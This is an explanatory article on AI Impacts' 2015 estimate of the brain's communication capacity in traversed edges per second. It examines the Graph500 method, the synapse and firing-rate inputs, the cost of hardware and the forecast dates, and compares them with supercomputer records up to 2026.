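# AI Impacts' 2015 estimate of the human brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS)

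## Why AI Impacts measured the brain by communication, and what TEPS measures

In May 2015 the research group AI Impacts estimated that the human brain performs between 18 trillion and 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). Computer scientists devised this unit to compare how quickly supercomputers move information. AI Impacts priced a machine with the brain's estimated capacity at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour and guessed that the price would fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

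Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014 to answer questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that affect present decisions. AI Impacts published the full calculation on 6 May 2015 in a reference page, *Brain performance in TEPS*. Grace (2015) summarised it the next day in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, which asked how large a computer must be to be as powerful as a human brain. Earlier writers had answered this by estimating how many calculations the brain performs, whereas AI Impacts counted messages.

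### The hardware milestone

The estimate matters for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive. We know from human brains that a certain amount of machinery, suitably organised, is enough for human-level thought, and as computing gets cheaper, that amount will become affordable. Grace (2015) had collected the existing forecasts in *How AI timelines are estimated* and found that about half of them extrapolated hardware in this way. The forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, uses the falling price of hardware to project when brain-equivalent hardware will be cheap, and adds a guess for how long the software will take. "Brain-equivalent" means only that the hardware matches the brain on the chosen measure, so it may still be unable to do anything a brain does.

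The forecast date depends heavily on what counts as cheap. Forecasters often picked a low figure, such as $1,000 for the whole machine, to be sure that someone would buy it. Grace replied that someone would be just as eager to build a human-level AI for a million dollars, and that choosing one price over the other shifts the date by around fifteen years. The TEPS forecast uses $100 an hour, roughly the cost of employing a well-paid person.

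The standard objection is that hardware achieves nothing without the right software, while good software may need much less hardware than a brain. Grace accepted most of this. In the board game Go, the strong program MoGo needed only 64 simulated games to reach the rating that the weaker FatMan reached with 1,024. In chess, computers caught up with people long before they had anything like a brain's capacity, because their programs played chess more efficiently than brains do. If hardware and software can generally substitute for each other in this way, the first human-level AI might use far more hardware than the brain or far less. Grace concluded that the arrival of brain-level hardware makes human-level AI only moderately more likely around that time.

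The date when hardware matches the brain is still worth estimating. In a post of 4 April 2015, Grace (2015) described two extreme cases. The brain might run on simple algorithms, so that anyone with enough hardware and some patience will soon match it, or it might depend on algorithmic secrets so deep that no conceivable amount of hardware could make up for them. Most possibilities lie somewhere between, and in those cases the date is informative but not decisive. If the world clearly passes the milestone and nothing happens, forecasters can drop the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. AI Impacts' *Research topic* rated the relative weight of hardware and software a high priority for study, partly because so little work on it seemed to exist.

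### Neurons as a graph

A neuron is a nerve cell. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike, or action potential, travels down its axon, a thin branching fibre, to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other cells, mostly by releasing a chemical. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points connected by links called edges. The brain can be treated as a graph, with neurons as points and synapses as edges, and its activity measured by how many edges carry a signal each second. AI Impacts counted each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one traversed edge, so a neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses that fires once a second contributes 5,000 TEPS.

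The more familiar measure of a computer's speed, floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), counts arithmetic: additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part.

### How a computer earns a TEPS score

A brain cannot sit the test from which the unit comes. That test is Graph500, which a committee of researchers from universities, industry and national laboratories began in 2010 as a complement to the Top500, the ranking of supercomputers by FLOPS. Bader, Berry and colleagues (2010), in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, specified the procedure. Their complaint was that supercomputers designed for physics simulations suited data-heavy work badly, and that nobody would improve matters without a way to measure them. A run goes like this:

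1. The machine generates a random graph. The operator chooses one number, the scale. A graph of scale 26, the smallest official size, has 2^26 points, or about 67 million, and every graph has sixteen times as many edges as points. To place an edge, the generator takes a table of all possible pairs of points, divides it into quarters, picks a quarter with odds of 57, 19, 19 and 5 per cent, divides that quarter again, and continues down to a single pair. The lopsided odds give some points a great many edges and others very few. The generator then shuffles the points' labels and the order of the edges, so that no machine can profit from neighbours lying close together in the list.
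2. The machine builds the graph in memory, in any format its programmers like. They report the time this takes, but it does not enter the search score.
3. It picks 64 starting points at random, each with a link to at least one other point.
4. From each starting point in turn it runs a breadth-first search: it finds all the neighbours of the start, then all their neighbours, and so on outward. For every point it reaches, it records a "parent", the point from which the search arrived. It may not run two searches at once.
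5. After each search, with the clock stopped, a checking program confirms that the parents form a tree without loops, that the tree covers everything reachable from the start, and that each of its links exists in the original graph. It also confirms that no edge joins two points whose distances from the start differ by more than one step.

A small graph shows what a TEPS score counts. It has six points, A to F, and seven edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–E, D–E and E–F. A search from A takes three steps.

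| Distance from A | Points found | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A (itself) |
| 1 | B and C | A for both |
| 2 | D and E | B for D, C for E |
| 3 | F | E |

A machine's score is TEPS = m / t, where m is the number of edges in the connected part of the graph that the search covered and t is the time the search took. If the search from A takes a millionth of a second, the machine scores seven million TEPS.

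All seven edges count, although only five of them appear in the tree of parents. Bader and colleagues left the choice of search method open, so a program can skip some edges. Suppose it finds B and C by following the edges from A, and then switches method. For each point still without a parent, it now checks the neighbours in alphabetical order and stops at the first one the search has already reached. It stops at B for D and at C for E, so it never examines the edge D–E, but that edge still counts towards the score. A full-sized graph has sixteen edges per point, and the tree needs at most about one edge in sixteen, so a program could skip a large share of them. A TEPS score therefore measures how fast a machine finishes a search of known size, and it can be well above the number of edges the machine examined per second. AI Impacts' count for the brain is generous for a different reason,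 which is that it includes every spike that arrives at a synapse, even though many arrivals pass no signal on. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003), which estimates how much energy human nerve cells use, assumes that half of all arrivals fail.

The reported score is the harmonic mean of the rates from the 64 searches, which is the proper average for speeds. Two searches of equal size at 10 and 30 million TEPS average 15 million, not 20 million, because the slower one takes three times as long.

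The test involves hardly any arithmetic. The machine is slowed down because each lookup determines the location of the next, often in a distant part of memory or on another processor, so it can fetch little in advance. Graph500 is still in use. For example, SPEC's *854.graph500_s*, a standard test for processors, is based on the same breadth-first search.

### The reasons for counting messages

AI Impacts measured communication mainly because it might be the bottleneck, as it often is in large computers. Doubling the number of processors more than doubles the connections they need to exchange data quickly. Ten processors with a direct line between every pair need 45 lines, and a hundred need 4,950. Engineers build sparser networks, in which messages take longer to arrive. Moving data can also use far more energy than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*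 cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. *Beyond scaling* extends the argument to brains, where the wiring between distant regions grows faster than the tissue it connects.

From this, AI Impacts reasoned that the brain probably has the same limit, because it is a very large computer that devotes a lot of its resources to signalling, and that a machine with similar abilities probably would too. It conceded that the inference about machines was not rigorous, since a machine with a different architecture might have a different bottleneck.

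AI Impacts also measured communication because it was more convenient. Physiologists can record spikes, which carry most of the brain's long-distance traffic, but nobody knows what to count as an "operation" in a neuron. Grace had illustrated this difficulty with a deliberately implausible case in which some neurons fire to compute, others fire only to stay ready, and no one can tell which are which. The idle firing would inflate a count of spikes too, but a forecaster would at least know what was being counted.

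AI Impacts also worried about special-purpose chips, which can perform one kind of calculation far faster than a general computer. Because of these chips, a forecast based on ordinary FLOPS prices might put the milestone too late. AI Impacts expected such chips to speed up communication much less, but said it had not looked into this.

The remaining reason was to get an estimate independent of earlier ones. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford had all estimated the brain's computation. A count of messages is subject to different errors, so agreement between the two approaches would be stronger evidence than agreement among the older estimates. This independence doesn't extend from the brain estimate to the forecast date. Graph500 was too new to have a price trend of its own, so AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* inferred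 how fast TEPS would get cheaper from the longer price record for FLOPS.

### How much energy the brain spends on communication

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. AI Impacts estimated that at least a tenth of the brain's energy goes to communication, by which it meant sending spikes along axons. It used Lennie's estimates for the human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Lennie assigned 13 per cent of the neocortex's energy to spikes and 28 per cent to resting potentials, the voltage a neuron must maintain to be able to fire. AI Impacts added these to get about 40 per cent. Axons account for about a third of the energy used by spikes, and AI Impacts suspected that their share of the resting energy was larger still. A third of 40 per cent is about 13 per cent, so AI Impacts put the share spent on communication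 at "at least 10%".

Most of that figure rests on the suspicion, because spikes in axons use only a third of 13 per cent, or about 4 per cent, of the neocortex's energy. Lennie's other measurements support the rest. The average neuron in the human neocortex has 100 millimetres of axon, 0.3 micrometres thick, and 10 millimetres of dendrite (the branches that receive signals), 0.9 micrometres thick. Axons thus make up about three quarters of the combined surface, and Lennie scaled resting energy use by surface area. If that use is even across the membrane, axons account for about 21 of the 28 per cent, and for around a quarter of the neocortex's energy in total. Lennie also left out the insulated stretches of axon that leave the cortex and re-enter it, which are the brain's long-distance connections, so 10 per cent looks like a safe minimum.

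Later research shifted the brain's estimated energy budget towards synapses. An early budget for rat cortex attributed 47 per cent of energy use to action potentials and 34 per cent to the currents they set off in receiving cells. According to *Synapses*, that budget was extrapolated from the giant axon of the squid, which wastes more energy per spike than the insulated axons of vertebrates. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives synaptic transmission 49 per cent, action potentials 9 per cent and resting potentials 20 per cent in grey matter, which holds the cell bodies, synapses and local wiring. In white matter, the bundles of long axons, resting potentials, which keep the axons ready to fire, take 58 per cent, while all signalling takes only 18 per cent.

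Communication uses a large share of grey matter's energy however synapses are classified, which is all that AI Impacts claimed, but these numbers can't establish that it uses more than computation. AI Impacts counted arrivals at synapses, and if synaptic transmission is communication, then communication uses well over half of the energy. But the currents that a synapse sets off are also the inputs that the receiving neuron adds up before it fires, and adding up inputs is computation in the ordinary sense. The 49 per cent that goes to synapses can therefore be counted as either.

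Communication is also not necessarily a bottleneck just because it uses a lot of energy. AI Impacts argued that evolution would have moved the resources elsewhere if communication were not worth so much at the margin. But when energy is allocated well, the last unit brings about the same benefit in every use, large or small. The large share that goes to axons shows that signalling takes a lot of energy and is worth it, but it doesn't show whether extra signalling would improve the brain more than extra computation would. The case for a bottleneck therefore rests mostly on the analogy with supercomputers, whose engineers can measure how long the processors wait for data.

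## Calculating the brain's TEPS, and testing the assumptions

AI Impacts calculated the brain's TEPS, the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second ("synapse-spikes"), with a single multiplication:

TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

AI Impacts calculated the low end by multiplying 1.8 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 spikes per second, which gives 1.8 × 10^13, or 18 trillion TEPS. It calculated the high end by multiplying 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 2 spikes per second, which gives 6.4 × 10^14, or 640 trillion TEPS. The high end is about 36 times the low end, mostly because the firing rates differ by a factor of 20, while the synapse counts differ by a factor of less than 2. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 107 trillion TEPS, but AI Impacts gave no central figure and attached no probabilities to the range, so there is no particular reason to treat the midpoint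 as a best guess.

### Counting the synapses

The synapse count comes from AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, which starts with the neocortex because AI Impacts knew of no convincing figures for the rest of the brain. The neocortex has about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. AI Impacts scaled this up to the whole brain in two ways, using the neocortex's share of the brain's volume and its share of the brain's energy use to estimate its share of synapses. The neocortex fills about 80 per cent of the volume, which suggests that the whole brain has 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex. It uses 44 per cent of the energy, which suggests 2.3 times as many. These factors give the range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.

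The two shares come from incompatible measurements. The 80 per cent comes from a single brain measured in 1981. The 44 per cent comes from Lennie, who assumed a neocortex of 475 cubic centimetres, which is only 37 per cent of the brain's volume and about half the size of the neocortex measured in 1981. He multiplied this volume by the energy used per gram to get the energy share, so a neocortex that filled 80 per cent of the brain would use over 90 per cent of its energy. The mismatch barely affects the synapse count, since scaling up by Lennie's 37 per cent gives 3.8 × 10^14 synapses, only slightly above the range. It has a larger effect on the firing rate, where AI Impacts used both shares in one equation.

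### How often neurons fire

The firing rate estimate is based mainly on Lennie's energy budget, which AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) explains step by step. Lennie calculated from brain scans of glucose use that the neocortex consumes 3.4 × 10^21 molecules a minute of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. About half of this powers the pumps that restore the balance of sodium and potassium across cell membranes. Maintaining resting potentials uses 1.3 × 10^21 molecules a minute, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes. The pumps use 2.2 × 10^9 molecules per spike, so the remaining energy is enough for each of the neocortex's 19 billion neurons to fire 0.16 times per second on average.

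Lennie elsewhere estimates that a spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP. This figure is higher because it includes the energy used to release and recycle chemical transmitters, about 9 per cent of the total, as well as the energy used by the pumps. AI Impacts noticed the difference but mistook it for a small error.

A more serious problem is that the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps use 60 per cent of the neocortex's ATP instead of 50, the rate rises to 0.30 spikes a second, and if they use 40 per cent, it falls to 0.02. Lennie also combined fairly extreme values that all reduce the energy a spike needs or increase the energy available, and reached 0.94. AI Impacts reasoned that even if nearly all the energy went to signalling, the rate would be at most eight times Lennie's estimate. It concluded that the average cortical neuron probably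 does not fire much more than once a second.

The two inputs to the TEPS formula also rest on different numbers of synapses per neuron. Lennie assumed 17,500 per cortical neuron, while AI Impacts' synapse count uses 7,000. Since more than half the energy a spike uses is spent at the synapses it reaches, neurons with fewer synapses could fire more often on the same energy. With 7,000 synapses, and Lennie's other figures unchanged, the energy budget allows about 0.23 spikes a second instead of 0.16. The neocortex then produces about 32 trillion synapse-spikes a second, compared with 22 trillion when AI Impacts combines 7,000 synapses with the 0.16 rate, and 53 trillion from Lennie's own figures. The energy budget limits synapse-spikes more tightly than it limits either input alone, because an error in the number of synapses partly cancels an error in the rate.

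Recent evidence suggests that Lennie's estimate of 17,500 synapses per neuron is too high. Lennie scaled up from rats, assuming that human neurons receive more synapses. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago examined over 15,000 synapses in macaques and mice and found two to five times fewer per neuron in the macaques. They studied only one part of the visual cortex, so the result may not hold for the human neocortex as a whole.

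### Extending the rate to the whole brain

In AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, the cortical figure becomes a rate for the whole brain through an assumption that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. With the shares given above,

whole-brain rate = 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44 = 0.29 spikes per second

Starting instead from a cortical rate of one spike per second, the same calculation gives 1.82.

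This is the weakest step in the calculation. Using Lennie's volume share (0.37 in place of 0.8) with Lennie's energy share gives 0.13 and 0.84, so the extension should lower the cortical rate slightly instead of nearly doubling it. The assumption behind the equation is also doubtful. Spikes take only 13 per cent of the energy in Lennie's budget, and most of the rest keeps cells alive and charged whether or not they fire, so two regions could differ considerably in energy use but hardly at all in firing.

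Neurons are also packed very unevenly. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that only 16 billion of an average 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. A calculation that weights tissue by volume therefore gives very little weight to about four fifths of the brain's neurons, so 0.29 is a poor estimate of how often the average neuron fires.

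It may be a better estimate of the rate at the average synapse, which the TEPS formula needs. If synapses fill the tissue fairly evenly, weighting by volume is the same as weighting by synapses. Most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells that, as AI Impacts notes, have only a handful of synapses each, so a plain average over neurons would give them far too much weight.

### The correction for silent neurons

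Electrodes in animals' brains usually record much higher rates. AI Impacts cited averages of 3 to 4 spikes per second in the visual cortex of cats, 9 in an older study of cats, and 14 to 18 in macaques. But an electrode detects a neuron only when it fires, so experimenters tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. Based on a survey of such experiments, AI Impacts took around 90 per cent of neurons to be effectively silent. If the recorded tenth produces nearly all the spikes, the true average is about a tenth of the recorded one, or 0.3 to 1.8 spikes per second.

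That agrees well with the 0.29 and 1.82 from the energy calculation, and AI Impacts settled on 0.1 to 2. The agreement offers only limited support because it depends on the assumed share of silent neurons, which the survey warned may vary widely between brain regions and experimental preparations. If half the macaque neurons were silent instead of nine tenths, the corrected average would be 7 to 9 spikes per second. AI Impacts called its two lines of reasoning relatively weak.

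### Whether newer data would move the range

New counts of neurons hardly affect the TEPS estimate, because the formula does not include the number of neurons in the brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, showed that the usual figure of 86 billion comes from four brains, and that with five more brains from another laboratory the average could be from 61 to 99 billion. The number of neurons in the cortex does affect the estimate, through the synapse count, and the studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain* give averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, the lowest average would halve the bottom of the synapse range. A direct count of neocortical synapses, which Zanichelli and colleagues also use, found 164 trillion and would raise the range by about a sixth. For the whole brain, they give 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, and the top of that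 range would triple AI Impacts' upper figure.

Newer firing rates mostly point towards the upper half of the range. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (2025) cites an average of about 1.15 spikes per second for excitatory neurons in the resting human cortex, against 4.3 in rats. Zanichelli and colleagues report recorded rates of 0.5 to 4, though the warning about silent neurons still applies. Estimates of the ceiling vary more. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) puts it at 3.1 spikes per second, the point at which firing would use more than the brain's whole normal energy supply. Lennie found the same with his most generous assumptions. Another energy analysis, *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), gives the cortex a maximum average of 9.6, which a brain might reach while working on a complex problem.

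The table applies each rate to AI Impacts' range of synapse counts.

| Basis for the firing rate | Spikes per second | Trillion TEPS |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' low end | 0.1 | 18–32 |
| Lennie's energy budget for the neocortex | 0.16 | 29–51 |
| AI Impacts' extension to the whole brain | 0.29 | 52–93 |
| Recent figure for the resting human cortex | 1.15 | 210–370 |
| AI Impacts' high end | 2 | 360–640 |
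| Lennie's ceiling with cheap spikes | 3.1 | 560–990 |
| 2020 estimate of the cortical maximum | 9.6 | 1,700–3,100 |

The 2015 range holds up reasonably well for a brain's ordinary activity. The recent cortical figure implies a few hundred trillion TEPS, and Lennie's implies a few tens of trillions. Only an estimate of the brain's maximum performance would need to go far above 640 trillion.

### Treating spikes as traversed edges

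Even with perfect biological data, the comparison with computers would depend on several assumptions about what to count. AI Impacts counted only signals between neurons and acknowledged that leaving out communication inside them might make the total too low. It argued that nearly all long-distance communication runs between neurons, and that this traffic is probably a substantial bottleneck by itself. Brains also have slower channels, such as chemicals that alter the behaviour of many neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues list these among features whose importance nobody yet understands well. A signal that changes over seconds would add little traffic to a count of spikes, even if the brain needs it to work.

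AI Impacts also assumed that one spike is equivalent to one traversed edge. A spike could carry more information than that, because its exact timing may matter. One author expected the difference to be less than about a factor of two, since finer timing adds information slowly. If a neuron fires once in a second and its targets can tell 1,000 different moments apart, the timing carries about 10 bits. With 2,000 moments, it carries about 11. AI Impacts had not looked into this further, but the way computers store graphs supports the assumption. *The BFS Kernel* (Kogge, 2016) describes a search program for IBM's Blue Gene/Q supercomputers in which the destination of each edge alone takes up 40 bits.

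The formula's use of neuron firing rates is harder to defend. They stand in for the rate at which synapses receive spikes, which Grace said had been too hard to discover. The two rates differ if busy neurons have unusually many or few outgoing synapses. For example, if nine neurons have 1,000 synapses each and fire 0.1 times a second, while a tenth neuron has 10,000 and fires 5 times a second, the true total is 50,900 synapse-spikes a second. Multiplying all 19,000 synapses by the average neuron's rate of 0.59 gives only about 11,200. These numbers are invented, and the error could equally be an overestimate, but this assumption alone could shift the answer several-fold.

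### The shape of the graph

The brain and the Graph500 test graphs look very different. AI Impacts compared the brain with a scale-41 graph, the largest that any machine had searched by 2014. In the table, each link counts once for each of the two points it joins, so the number of links per point is twice the total number of links divided by the number of points.

| | Human brain | Largest Graph500 graph |
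|---|---|---|
| Points | about 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
| Links per point | 3,600–6,400 | 32 |
| Total links | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^13 |

AI Impacts expected the number of edges per point to matter little, because the time for a breadth-first search depends on the total number of edges and hardly at all on how they are divided among points. It argued that ten linked points with ten links each behave much like one point with about ninety. But it expected each edge to become slightly harder to follow as the graph grows, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of edges. Going from the test graph to the largest estimate for the brain adds only about 7 per cent to the difficulty of following each edge.

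Memory is a bigger obstacle. By Kogge's figures, a Graph500 graph needs about 281 bytes per point, or 18 per edge. At that rate the brain's graph would fill 3.2 to 5.6 petabytes, while Sequoia, the Blue Gene/Q machine that searched the scale-41 graph, had 1.6 petabytes of memory. Kogge's measurements also show that TEPS can fall when a graph is large for the machine. Most Blue Gene/Q systems held about 17 million points per node (one of the small computers that make up a supercomputer), and the best of them scored 0.375 billion TEPS per node. A system with 1.07 billion points per node scored 0.0094 billion, about a fortieth as much. Differences in software or storage may explain part of the drop, but a machine's TEPS score does not hold for graphs of every size.

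The links in Graph500's graphs are random, which AI Impacts took to be an especially hard case, and it expected a graph with more local connections to be easier. McCaslin (2018), a later study for AI Impacts, estimated that long-range fibres make up only about 20 per cent of the total length of the brain's wiring. Most of the wiring is therefore local, which should make the brain's task easier than the benchmark's.

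Simulations offer a partial test of whether the number of links per neuron matters. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) modelled 1.5 billion neurons and raised the number of incoming synapses per neuron from 100 to 1,000. Communication traffic and total communication time both rose. But the total number of synapses also rose tenfold, and the number of processors rose too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of denser connections from the effect of having more connections overall.

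### Credit for edges that no machine inspects

The search of the six-point graph skipped an edge by switching methods, a technique called direction-optimizing search. Kogge credits it to Scott Beamer and says it can reduce the number of edges searched by up to a factor of ten. In his outline of the Blue Gene/Q program, the machine selects the search direction at every step, either outward from the points it has reached or back from those it has not.

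This shortcut wouldn't work for a brain. A search needs only one route to each point, so it can ignore the others, but a neuron adds up its inputs, and leaving some out could change whether it fires. A machine that scores 100 trillion TEPS might examine as few as 10 trillion edges a second, while a brain with the same score receives 100 trillion spikes a second. Matching scores could therefore make the machine look up to ten times more capable than it is at handling the brain's kind of traffic. This error is larger than the one AI Impacts expected from equating a spike with a traversed edge, and it always makes the machine look better.

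### A minimum for simulating a brain

AI Impacts suggested treating its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain in enough detail to include its connections and the firing of its neurons. A computer running such a simulation in real time would have to deliver each neuron's spikes to all the synapses it sends signals to, in addition to any other work. The bound does not measure intelligence, and it does not apply to a machine that does the same tasks without simulating a brain.

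Simulations of spiking neurons are a closer comparison to the brain than graph searches are, and they have reached the scale of the human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. At AI Impacts' firing rates, a network of that size produces 10 to 200 trillion synapse-spikes per simulated second. A machine that took 100 seconds to simulate each second would need to handle only a hundredth as many synapse-spikes per second of real time.

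The simulation sustained 24 petaflops, or 24 × 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. This is about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak, so arithmetic did not limit its speed. Feng and colleagues blame irregular communication and memory. Messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, but the network runs at full efficiency only with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages sent singly would use about 4 per cent of its capacity. The simulator must also reproduce each connection's own delay, which Graph500 does not require. Feng and colleagues used these delays to send some spikes early, bundled with others going the same way.

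All this supports AI Impacts' decision to measure communication, but also suggests that a machine needs more than a high TEPS score to run a brain-sized network. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. Feng and colleagues' program can avoid part of the memory problem by recalculating a synapse's properties each time it needs them instead of storing them. This uses plentiful arithmetic to save scarce memory, although the machine must still transmit the spikes.

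## From TEPS to a price and a date, and how the forecast has fared

When AI Impacts made its estimate in 2015, the world's best computer for graph searches was Sequoia, the Blue Gene/Q machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It scored 23,751 GTEPS (billion TEPS), or about 24 trillion TEPS, which was already just inside the brain's estimated range of 18 to 640 trillion. The top of that range is about 27 times Sequoia's score. AI Impacts concluded that if communication is the main bottleneck, existing hardware could probably perform at the level of a brain, or at least at a thirtieth of it. But Sequoia cost more per hour than almost any employee, so AI Impacts also estimated when the same capacity would become cheap.

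### What a GTEPS-hour cost in 2015

AI Impacts priced capacity by the GTEPS-hour, a billion TEPS for one hour. The laboratory told reporters it had spent roughly $250 million on Sequoia. AI Impacts spread this cost over five years, the age at which Roadrunner, an earlier supercomputer, went out of service. It assumed electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, which industrial users seemed to pay in parts of Canada.

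- Hardware: $250 million / 43,830 hours = $5,704 an hour
- Electricity: 7,890 kilowatts × $0.05 = $394 an hour
- Total: $6,098 an hour / 23,751 GTEPS = $0.26 per GTEPS-hour

Electricity makes up 6 per cent of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on the machine's purchase price and lifetime. With a lifetime of three years, which AI Impacts used elsewhere to compare the costs of supercomputers, the total would be $0.42.

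AI Impacts had looked for the prices of the eight machines with the highest scores and found five, mostly in second-hand reports.

| Machine | GTEPS | Price ($ million) | $ per GTEPS-hour | Adjusted for unused cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 23,751 | 250 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| K computer | 19,585 | 1,000 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Mira | 14,982 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2,061 | 390 | 4.75 | 0.30 |
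| Blue Joule | 1,427 | 55.3 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The last column corrects for machines that ran the test on only part of their hardware. China's Tianhe-2 used 6 per cent of its cores, the units of a processor that each run their own instructions. AI Impacts multiplied each machine's price by the share of its cores in use, which cut Tianhe-2's figure from $4.75 to $0.30. This assumes that a machine's price is proportional to its number of cores, which AI Impacts thought unlikely to be exactly true but better than no correction. The adjusted price also may not hold at the scale of a brain, because even the bottom of the brain's range is nine times Tianhe-2's score and communication gets harder as machines grow.

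TEPS on Mira, at Argonne National Laboratory, appear three times cheaper than on Sequoia, but AI Impacts distrusted Mira's price. The $50 million figure was projected in advance by an unknown source, and Argonne paid for Mira out of a $180 million grant. If Mira cost more than about $160 million, its TEPS were more expensive than Sequoia's. Mira is also the same model as Sequoia and draws exactly half the power, so a fifth of Sequoia's price seems low. AI Impacts therefore used Sequoia's $0.26.

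That figure leaves out staff, buildings and software. AI Impacts found one presentation suggesting that a large supercomputer can cost more than five times its hardware price over several years, but thought this was too high for a machine that runs AI. Multiplying the price by five would move the forecast date back by just under three years.

As a rough check, AI Impacts also priced an iPad 3, which cost $349.99 and scored 0.0304 GTEPS. Spread over five years, that is $0.26 per GTEPS-hour before electricity, the same as Sequoia's price. AI Impacts took this as a sign that the price per GTEPS-hour probably did not differ much between small and large machines.

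### From the price to a date

Multiplying $0.26 by the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS gives about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. For comparison, AI Impacts calculated that the highest-paid chief executives earned at least $12,000 an hour. To compete with a person who costs $100 an hour, the price had to fall 47-fold at the low end of the range and 1,700-fold at the high end. AI Impacts assumed that the number of TEPS a dollar buys grows tenfold every four years, which gives

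years = 4 × log10(current hourly price / $100)

The result is 4 × log10(47) = 6.7 years for the low end and 4 × log10(1,700) = 12.9 years for the high end. AI Impacts rounded these to "seven to thirteen years" in its calculation but wrote "seven to fourteen years" in its summary. Counting from May 2015, the wider range gives a date between 2022 and 2029.

The growth rate is the least certain part of this calculation. Graph500 had existed for only five years, and its early scores were a poor guide to the long-term trend. The top score rose about 3,000-fold in two years, partly because operators were testing existing machines for the first time, and then levelled off. Better software may also have raised scores, since Sequoia scored lower in June 2012 than it did later. AI Impacts therefore used the trend in FLOPS per dollar, which had grown tenfold roughly every four years for a quarter of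 a century. It justified this by showing that the leading machines all had similar ratios of TEPS to FLOPS.

Similar ratios at one moment are weak evidence about growth. Many of the leading machines were Blue Gene/Qs, and machines of the same design and age would have similar ratios even if the ratio was changing. There was also reason to expect it to change. AI Impacts' notes quote Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories on the "tremendous imbalance" between computers' ability to calculate and their ability to move data. If manufacturers kept improving arithmetic faster than communication, TEPS per dollar would grow more slowly than FLOPS per dollar. AI Impacts said it was fairly unsure of the rate. If tenfold growth takes eight years instead of four, the same formula gives dates between 2028 and 2041.

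### Graph500 records since 2014

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that Fujitsu developed with the research institute RIKEN, took first place on the Graph500 list in 2020. Its listed performance rose from 70,980 GTEPS (Graph500, 2020) to 102,956 GTEPS (Graph500, 2021) and 137,096 GTEPS (Graph500, 2023). In November 2024 it became the first machine to pass 200,000 GTEPS, according to Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in HPCG and Graph500 rankings* (2024).

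A year later NVIDIA doubled that record with 8,192 of its H100 chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use heavily for training AI models. The cluster is in a Dallas data centre of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

| Date | Machine | Trillion TEPS | Edges in the test graph (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 23.8 | 35 |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | 71.0 | 18 |
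| November 2021 | Fugaku | 103.0 | 35 |
| May 2023 | Fugaku | 137.1 | 70 |
| November 2024 | Fugaku | 204.1 | 141 |
| November 2025 | NVIDIA's H100 cluster | 410 | 35 |

The best score is now well inside the brain's range, at about two thirds of the upper end. It rose 17-fold in eleven years, a rate of tenfold in roughly nine years. Sequoia and the H100 cluster searched graphs of the same size, so their scores are directly comparable. A search took Sequoia about 1.5 seconds and the cluster less than a tenth of a second. Fugaku's 2024 run used the graph closest in size to the brain, which has 180 to 320 trillion synapses.

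The H100 cluster, which Graph500 lists as eos-dfw, still ranked first in June 2026, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of the rankings by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that ran the brain-sized simulation, entered the ranking in second place, ahead of Fugaku.

Much of this progress came from software. Fugaku's score nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024 on the same machine, though the operators may have changed how much of it they used. NVIDIA's engineers rewrote how their chips exchange data. Programs for large graphs often leave the data where it is and send small "active messages", which carry instructions to the node that holds the data. These messages travel in bundles to use the network efficiently. CPUs had handled them with hundreds of threads (streams of instructions that run at the same time). In NVIDIA's version, GPUs send and process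 the messages with hundreds of thousands of threads and pass them straight to the network.

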